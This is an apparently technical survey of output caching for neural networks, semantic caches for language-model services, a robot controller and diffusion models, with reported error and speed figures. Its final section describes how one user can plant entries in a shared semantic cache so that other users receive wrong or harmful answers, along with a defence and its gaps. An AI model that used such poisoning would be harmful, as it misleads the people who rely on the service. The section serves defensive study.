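A certificate proves that an output is stable within the certified ball, not that it is correct, so a cache that stores a wrong output will return it for every input in the ball. Mao and colleagues found that certified models share many mistakes, so checking the output against a second certified network might not reveal the error.

A network can also classify the stored input correctly but misclassify another input in the same ball because it ignores a change that matters. Tramèr and colleagues call this excessive invariance. They studied an MNIST network with a certified robust accuracy of 87% at an L-infinity radius of 0.4, and altered images within that radius so that people would read them as a different digit. An automated method found the most similar image of another digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original.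 One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand.

Forty people then labelled the images. The network kept the original label for 96% of the 100 automated images but agreed with the people on only 63%. It agreed with them on 12% of the handmade images. The proof was correct, but the region it covered included images of other digits.

Such images are constructed deliberately, and ordinary handwriting would rarely produce one. The radius of 0.4 is also very large, since it allows each pixel to change by 102 grey levels. The certified balls for colour photographs are far too small to turn a bird into a pineapple, but they can still allow a small detail to change. Within an L2 radius of 0.42, a warning lamp that fills one pixel can change by 61 grey levels in all three colours. If that turns the lamp from off to on, a network that keeps the same label has failed to detect the change.

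A better measure of distance won't solve this in general. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always places inputs with the same true label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard as classifying every input correctly. With such a distance, you could classify a new image by finding the nearest labelled example.

Training for larger regions can make the problem worse. In experiments on altered digits, networks trained to withstand larger changes agreed with people less often. Adding rotated and shifted images to the training data helped, but the networks trained for large radii still did worse than an ordinary one. A cache designer who chooses a network for its large certified balls may therefore get more cache hits, but with a network that is less sensitive to changes that matter.

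Certificates can still expose some of these errors. If two inputs have different correct labels and one lies inside the other's certified ball, the network must be wrong about at least one. An operator can check for such errors with pairs of similar inputs that should have different labels, such as a control panel with its lamp on and the same panel with its lamp off.

### Answers that go stale

An answer can also become wrong while the query stays the same. A spam filter may correctly accept a message in January, but by March criminals may be using the same wording for fraud. The distance between the two inputs is zero, the weights haven't changed and the certificate still holds. A forward pass in March would return the same wrong answer, so the operator has to update the model as well as clear the cache.

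A cache can return an outdated output when the model receives fresh information that the cache doesn't compare. Suppose someone asks a language model for a shop's opening hours and the service adds the shop's current web page to the prompt. If the cache compares only the question, it may return last month's hours when a forward pass would have given the new ones. The web page is part of the model's input, so any certificate has to cover it. If the cache also compares the page, a changed page causes a miss, at least in an exact-match cache.

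The same applies to the date, the user's account and a robot's current instructions. The service still has to retrieve them for every query to check whether they have changed, which reduces the time a cache hit saves. An expiry time avoids this retrieval, but someone has to choose it based on how quickly the facts change, which can't be determined from the network's weights.

### When matching the model is enough

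A defender of certified caching can reply that the cache only has to match the model, which is a good answer for a deterministic classifier. If every hit returns the label that a forward pass would have given, the cache adds no errors, whether or not the inputs are familiar. Any mistakes the classifier makes in fog would remain if the cache were switched off.

Matching the model is enough when the goal is to reproduce the model's own output. A company that repeats a regression test on a fixed classifier wants the same labels as before, including the wrong ones. A simulation of a deployed controller must likewise reproduce the controller's behavior, including its mistakes. In a live service, matching the model is enough if the operator has separately established that the model is accurate under current conditions and can detect when it no longer is.

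When a language model chooses its words partly at random, a cache can change who gets wrong answers. If the model answers a question wrongly 10% of the time, about 100 of the next 1,000 people who ask it will get a wrong answer without a cache. With a cache, all 1,000 will get the stored answer, whether it is right or wrong. The average error rate over many questions is unchanged, but asking again no longer gives a user another chance of a correct answer.

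A cache also removes information that could reveal a shift. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* tests a method that estimates accuracy without labels, using the network's confidence on new inputs. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the estimates differed from the true accuracy by 4.9 percentage points on average. A cache hit produces no new confidence score, and the stored score belongs to an older input. Misses produce new scores but overrepresent unusual queries.

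An operator can restore this information by running the network on a random 1% of hits, which gives up about 1% of the computation saved. The new scores show whether confidence is falling on the queries that the cache answers. The sample also tests the certificates. If a certificate is sound and allows for rounding, the fresh label should always match the cached one, so a single mismatch would mean that the proof, the software or one of their assumptions is wrong.

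## What guarantees do other caches offer instead?

A certificate computed from the weights covers every query in a region before any of them arrives. Most other caches offer weaker guarantees. Some check each reuse when the query arrives, and others only limit how often a reused output is wrong.

### Checking a reuse against the current problem

*CacheMPC* (Khandelwal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes a cache for a four-legged walking robot. The cached outputs are solutions to an optimisation problem rather than outputs of a neural network. About 50 times a second, the robot's controller uses model predictive control to plan how hard each foot should push on the ground over the next quarter of a second. It looks for the forces that best balance following the intended motion against keeping the forces small, while staying within fixed limits and not making the feet slip. A walking robot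 keeps returning to similar positions, so an old plan is often nearly right for a new moment.

The cache finds an old plan by comparing 18 numbers that describe the robot's actual and desired velocity and the positions of its feet. It searches only among plans made with the same feet on the ground, and it can adjust the plan it finds to the robot's current state. The plan must then be feasible, meaning that its forces satisfy the current limits, which takes a single matrix multiplication to check. Its cost also must not be much higher than that of the best possible plan.

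Weak duality, a basic fact about optimisation, makes the second test possible without finding the best plan, which is the computation the cache is supposed to save. Suppose the controller could break the limits, but a penalty was added to its cost for doing so and a credit was subtracted for staying inside them. The best legal plan would cost no more under these rules than before, so the minimum under the new rules can't be higher than the true minimum. This holds for any non-negative penalty weights. Subtracting the new minimum from the stored plan's cost therefore gives an upper limit on the plan's excess cost.

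For example, suppose we choose a force u between 0 and 2 to minimize ½u² − 3u. The minimum is −4, at u = 2. A stored plan of u = 1.8 gives −3.78, so its true excess is 0.22. If there is no penalty for breaking the limits, the minimum is −4.5, at u = 3, and the test proves only that the excess is at most 0.72. With a penalty of 1 for each unit above the upper limit, the minimum is exactly −4, and the test gives the true excess.

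Khandelwal and colleagues set all prices to zero. The bound is then always valid and needs only one matrix factorisation, but it overstates the excess whenever the limits matter. In the example, the bound is 0.5 even for the best plan, so a strict cache would reject that plan. The robot's cache is more lenient and accepts a plan if the bound is at most 5 plus half the absolute value of the plan's cost. In simulated walking, the allowed excess ranged from 10 to 130.

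The proof doesn't depend on where the plan came from. If the search returns an unsuitable neighbour, or the adjustment is wrong, the plan fails the test and the controller solves the problem from scratch.

### What the check did to speed and safety

The table gives the time per planning step in microseconds, for simulated walking on a workstation and for the robot's onboard computer. The last column covers the version that also adjusts the stored plan.

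| | No cache | Cache without the check | Cache with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, median | 711 | 28 | 207 |
| Simulation, mean | 759 | 184 | 865 |
| Robot, median | 1,883 | 101 | 3,342 |
| Robot, mean | 1,966 | 1,324 | 2,910 |

Without the check, the cache made the median step about 25 times as fast in simulation and 18.7 times as fast on the robot. With the check, the median step in simulation was 3.4 times as fast, but the mean step was slower than with no cache. On the robot, the median step was 1.8 times slower.

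The slowdown comes from failed checks. On the robot, 55.8% of queries had a close enough neighbour in the cache, but only 16.0% had one that passed. These figures come from separate runs, but if the runs were comparable, the check rejected about 71% of the candidates. Solving the problem directly took about 1.9 milliseconds, while a query took about 0.5 if it passed and 3.5 if it failed. Each pass therefore saved about 1.4 milliseconds and each failure added about 1.6, so more than half of the queries would have had to pass for the cache to save time. Better prices might let many of the rejected plans pass. The cache already stores the prices from each earlier solution, but Khandelwal and colleagues haven't yet used them in the test.

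Khandelwal and colleagues also looked for a safety benefit by pushing the simulated robot hard enough that it often fell. In one test, it stayed up in 19 of 50 trials with no cache, 28 with the unchecked cache and 31 with the checked and adjusted one. In another, with a simpler controller, the numbers were 10, 9 and 6. None of the differences from having no cache was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and they conclude that their experiments can't determine what the check contributes to safety.

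Fifty trials can easily miss a real difference, so this doesn't prove that unchecked reuse is safe. But there are good reasons why the check might matter little. In the first test, a second controller used a fuller model of the robot to correct the planned forces before they reached the joints. The check also limits a cost in a model that treats the robot as one rigid body, and a plan with a higher cost in that model doesn't necessarily make the robot fall.

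### Why a neural network has no comparable test

The best plan is the legal plan with the lowest cost, regardless of how a solver finds it, so a cache can compare any proposed plan with that definition. The comparison is useful because this problem is convex, and the right dual variables make the lower bound equal the true minimum. In a non-convex problem, weak duality still holds, but the gap between the bound and the minimum may stay large for every choice of dual variables.

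The output of a neural network usually has no such definition. The network's label for a photograph is whatever its calculation produces, and in general the only way to check a cached label is to run the network. A test that takes much less computation than a forward pass has to rely on something proved earlier about nearby inputs, which means using certified regions, with all their difficulties.

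Language models are a partial exception. Writing a 200-token answer takes 200 forward passes, one after another, but a model can check 200 proposed tokens in a single pass. *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to check a smaller model's draft, and a cache could check a stored answer the same way. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, a stored answer that passes is exactly what the model would have written, apart from rounding. The check still runs the whole model on the question and the answer, so it saves waiting time more than arithmetic. It also rejects a stored answer for differences in wording that don't change the meaning, such as "big" where the model would now write "large".

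For some questions, a program can check directly whether a stored answer is correct. If the answer gives 7 as a factor of 91, one division confirms it. Such a test may accept an answer that the model wouldn't have given, but most users would be happy with that. However, few questions have answers this easy to check.

### A separate rule for every entry

Semantic caches can instead limit how often they return a wrong answer. In vCache, by Schroeder and colleagues, the operator sets a limit δ on the share of queries that get an answer different from the model's own.

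A single similarity threshold can't do this well. In a test with 45,000 classification prompts, the average similarity to the stored prompt was nearly the same whether the stored answer could be reused (0.84) or not (0.85). The best threshold also varied between entries, from 0.71 to 1.0. So vCache learns a rule for each entry, in the following steps.

1. It finds the stored prompt most similar to the new one and measures their similarity s.
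2. It looks up that entry's record, which lists the similarity of earlier prompts and whether the stored answer matched a fresh one.
3. It fits an S-shaped curve to the record. The curve puts the probability that the stored answer is right at 1/(1 + e^(−γ(s − t))), where t is the similarity at which the odds are even and γ sets how steep the curve is.
4. A short record leaves the curve uncertain, so vCache uses a pessimistic version of it. This gives a lower limit α on the probability that the stored answer is right.
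5. It calls the model with probability τ = 1 − δ/(1 − α), and otherwise returns the stored answer. If τ comes out negative, it always returns the stored answer.
6. After a call, it gives the user the fresh answer and adds the comparison to the entry's record. If the stored answer would have been wrong, the new prompt and its answer become a new entry.

A user gets a wrong answer only if the cache skips the call and the stored answer is wrong. The probability of this is at most (1 − τ)(1 − α), and the formula for τ sets this bound equal to the limit δ. With a limit of 1%, the cache calls the model 80% of the time if α is 0.95, half the time if α is 0.98, and never if α is 0.99 or higher. These random calls, known as exploration, keep the error rate within the limit and provide the evidence that lets the cache make fewer calls later.

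Schroeder and colleagues prove that the probability of a correct answer is at least 1 − δ at every stage. The proof assumes that prompts are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that the S-shaped curve is right for every entry. To support the curve, they plot results for the two entries with the most comparisons in one run (42 and 33) and for all entries combined. Most entries have far less data, so the curve's shape can't be tested for a typical entry. The program also departs slightly from the theorem, because it allows for uncertainty in t but treats the fitted γ as exact.

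Even if both assumptions hold, the probability applies to all prompts at a given similarity as a group, not to a particular prompt. An entry for "Is 97 a prime number?" may have answered many paraphrases correctly. If "Is 91 a prime number?" is just as similar, the cache will treat the entry as equally reliable for that question, although the stored answer is wrong for 91.

### What an error limit counts

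Schroeder and colleagues ran 45,000 classification prompts through a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The table shows their results, with an added column for the number of wrong answers divided by the number of hits.

| Error limit | Hit rate | Wrong answers, share of all queries | Wrong answers, share of hits | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cache | 0% | 0% | none | 240 minutes |
| 1% | 18.1% | 0.4% | 2.2% | 214 minutes |
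| 2% | 35.5% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 170 minutes |
| 3% | 40.2% | 1.4% | 3.5% | 160 minutes |

The cache's error rate stayed within the limit every time, but that rate is calculated over all queries, with every fresh answer counted as correct. Among cached answers alone, the error rate exceeded the limit in all three runs.

This is still much better than a fixed threshold. On a set of chat prompts, a cache with a similarity threshold of 0.99 answered 37% of queries and got 2.5% of all queries wrong, while vCache with an error limit of 2% answered 41% and got 0.5% wrong. The error rate of a fixed threshold also tends to rise as the cache fills, because a new prompt is more likely to closely resemble a cached prompt that needs a different answer.

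### The unspent error budget

A cache whose error rate is far below the limit could have answered more queries. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) found that vCache made only 12% to 55% of the errors its limit permitted on three public collections of queries in random order.

One cause is that vCache learns about each entry only from that entry's own comparisons. In practice, it doesn't return a stored answer until the entry has at least four comparisons, and between 33% and 64% of its decisions involved an entry with fewer. The other cause is that vCache applies the limit to every query separately, so a safe query can't offset a slightly riskier one.

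Suppose that out of 1,000 queries, 500 have a stored answer with a 0.2% chance of being wrong, 200 have one with a 4% chance, and 300 have no usable match. With an error limit of 1%, vCache's rule reuses all 500 of the safer answers but only 50 of the 200 riskier ones, even if it has perfect knowledge of these chances. This produces three wrong answers on average. Reusing all 700 would produce nine on average, which is still below the ten that the limit allows.

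Cui and colleagues built a cache called Surplus that uses its error budget in this way. It groups prompts that have proved to be paraphrases, so a new entry can use evidence from its whole group. It then estimates each query's risk, sorts queries into 48 bins by risk, and answers queries from the safest bins first, until the estimated errors reach about three quarters of the budget.

Surplus also audits its cached answers by calling the model on a random fifth of the queries it would otherwise have answered from the cache. It serves four such queries for every one it audits, so each wrong answer found in an audit suggests that users received about four others. If the estimated errors exceed the budget, Surplus closes some of the riskier bins.

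On the shuffled collections, Surplus answered 40% more queries than vCache. With a limit of 1%, its hit rate was 25.5% on chat prompts and 6.9% on web searches, compared with 16.4% and 3.5% for vCache. Cui and colleagues tested five collections with three limits each, and Surplus stayed within the limit in all 15 cases, never using more than 84% of its budget. On a busy server, it cut the average waiting time by 32%, compared with 24% for vCache.

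Despite this record, no theorem keeps Surplus's final error rate below the limit. Cui and colleagues prove that the audit estimate is right on average for any sequence of queries, without assuming independent prompts or an S-shaped curve. But by the time an audit finds an error, other users may already have received it. Surplus also accepts, by design, some queries whose own risk is above the limit, which vCache's rule is meant to avoid.

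Both caches depend on who decides whether two answers match. On a set of chat prompts, they returned only 44% to 62% as many stored answers when a larger language model judged the matches as when a smaller one did. On web searches, the standard labels were more lenient than human reviewers' judgments, so users might find more errors than the limit allows.

A guarantee can also apply to average loss, which counts both computation and errors. Atalar, Beyene and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving*, study conversations, where a message such as "Yes, that's right" needs a different reply each time. Embedding distance was a poor guide to which replies the cache could reuse, scoring 0.62 to 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their cache learns the risk of an unacceptable reply from a judge's verdicts and weighs it against the computation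 saved, using a set penalty for each such reply. They prove that if similar conversations recur, the cache's average loss approaches a benchmark based on the best possible cache. In tests on two kinds of conversation, 8.2% and 13.1% of requests still got an unacceptable reply from the cache, which the guarantee allows as long as the computation saved outweighs the penalties.

### Calibrated reuse inside a diffusion model

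Diffusion models, which generate images and video, start with random noise and refine it in many steps. Each step normally takes a full pass through the network, but neighbouring steps often produce similar outputs, so a cache can reuse the output of an earlier step. Ideally, the cache would reuse that output until the network's output had changed by a set amount. Measuring that change would require the passes that the cache is meant to skip, so existing methods estimate it from something quick to compute, such as the change in the output of the network's first layers. If the estimate is too low, the cache keeps using an outdated output.

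In *Conformal Cache*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) add a safety allowance to the estimated change at each step. To set the allowances, they run the model on 100 prompts without caching and record how far each estimate falls short of the true change. The allowance for each step is the 96th smallest of its 100 shortfalls. If a new prompt comes from the same source, its shortfall at that step is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined order, so the chance that it exceeds the allowance is at most 5 in 101, or just under 5%. This technique, called split conformal prediction, works for any distribution of shortfalls.

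The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over prompts. For example, the allowance could be too small for half of all prompts about crowds if those prompts are rare and the allowance is rarely too small for others. The guarantee also applies to each timestep separately, so over five reused steps, the chance that at least one allowance is too small could be as high as 25%.

Caching itself also weakens the guarantee. Reusing an output slightly changes the picture that the next step receives, so the shortfalls no longer come from the same source as those in the calibration runs, where every step used a fresh output.

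To measure the effect, Wu and colleagues generated videos for 100 new prompts and ran the full network at every step as a check. The allowance was large enough for 89.11% of the 5,140 skipped passes, below the nominal 95%. Of the 1,366 segments, or unbroken runs of reuse, 93.70% stayed within the permitted total change throughout, and the others overran by one step on average. The percentage for segments can be higher than the one for passes because a segment may stay within the total even if one of its allowances is too small.

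These segments met a fairly lenient criterion. The allowances make the cache refresh more often, so Wu and colleagues raised the permitted change from 0.08 to 0.13 to match the speed of the original method. The system also shrinks its allowances after each successful segment, until they may cover only half of the calibration prompts, and enlarges them after a failure. The theorem's 95% applies only when the allowances are at their largest.

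In practice, the method keeps outputs closer to those of the uncached model. On a set of generated images, at about twice the uncached speed, it reduced the typical difference in pixel values from roughly 10% of the full range to 6%, which is still a visible difference.

### Every query, this query or the average query

The guarantees differ in what they cover and in what they require of the queries.

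| Method | What the guarantee covers | What it assumes about queries |
|---|---|---|
| Certified region | Every query in the region | Nothing |
| CacheMPC | The query under test | Nothing |
| vCache | The average over prompts at a given similarity to an entry | Independent draws from one distribution, and an S-shaped curve for each entry |
| Surplus | An estimate of total errors that is right on average, with no proven limit | Nothing, if the choice of audits is random |
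| Conformal Cache | The average over prompts, at one timestep | The same source as the calibration runs |

A check at query time only has to hold for the query received, while a certified region must also hold for inputs that nobody will ever send. The check can accept a distant neighbour whose plan happens to be good, but it must run again for every query.

A guarantee about the average error rate requires no proof about any particular query, so it allows far more reuse. Many services can accept such a guarantee. For example, a shop may accept its chatbot's cache causing one wrong answer in 200 because it saves time, especially if the model makes more mistakes than that on its own.

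However, a limit on the average error rate doesn't control who gets the errors. A 1% limit allows 10,000 wrong answers in a million queries. If one question makes up 0.5% of the traffic, a cache could answer it wrongly every time and stay within the overall limit. Averages are also poorly suited to rare but serious errors, because confirming a rate below one in a million takes about three million test queries without a mismatch.

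### Queries that change, and queries that someone chooses

Cui and colleagues tested how well a limit on the average error rate holds when the queries change. They used conformal methods to calibrate a single similarity threshold on the first 10% of a stream of queries, then kept it fixed. On a stream sorted by topic, so that later queries differed from earlier ones, the error rate reached 18 times the limit.

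vCache did much better because it keeps learning. It broke its limit in only one of the 15 cases, on the same sorted stream, and its error rate there was at most 1.43 times the limit. But its rule has a blind spot. Once an entry's record is good enough at some similarity, vCache stops calling the model for prompts at that similarity, so it gets no direct evidence if the stored answer later becomes wrong for them. Surplus keeps auditing a fifth of its hits however good the record is, which costs it some hits but lets it detect such a change.

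Hostile queries are a harder problem because their senders choose them to cause errors. An error rate measured on ordinary prompts doesn't limit how often such queries succeed. Liang and colleagues study semantic caches shared by many users, where one person can plant an entry that gives others a wrong or harmful answer. In their main experiments, 79% to 95% of the entries planted in an unprotected cache matched the question they targeted.

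Their defence, LaCache, adds a check at query time. When the cache finds a match, a language model writes the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer, and the cache reuses the stored answer only if the two openings have similar meanings. In the main experiments, this check reduced the share of successful matches to 0–4%. The check also rejected some legitimate reuse. With one embedding model, the share of harmless paraphrases that got a stored answer fell from 100% to 90% or 93%, depending on the language model. With another, it fell from 95% to about 85%.

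Liang and colleagues prove that LaCache detects planted answers with high probability under two main assumptions: the wrong answer differs substantially in meaning from the right one, and the difference shows in the opening words. They acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover subtle misinformation. An answer with one wrong dose or date could fall into this category. In a test where the opening words often gave no warning, 17% of attacks succeeded.

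A certificate computed from the network's weights needs no such assumptions, but it can't protect a semantic cache, which measures distance differently from the proof. If a classifier's cache uses sound certificates that account for rounding, an attacker could fill the memory with useless entries but couldn't make the cache return a label that the network wouldn't give.
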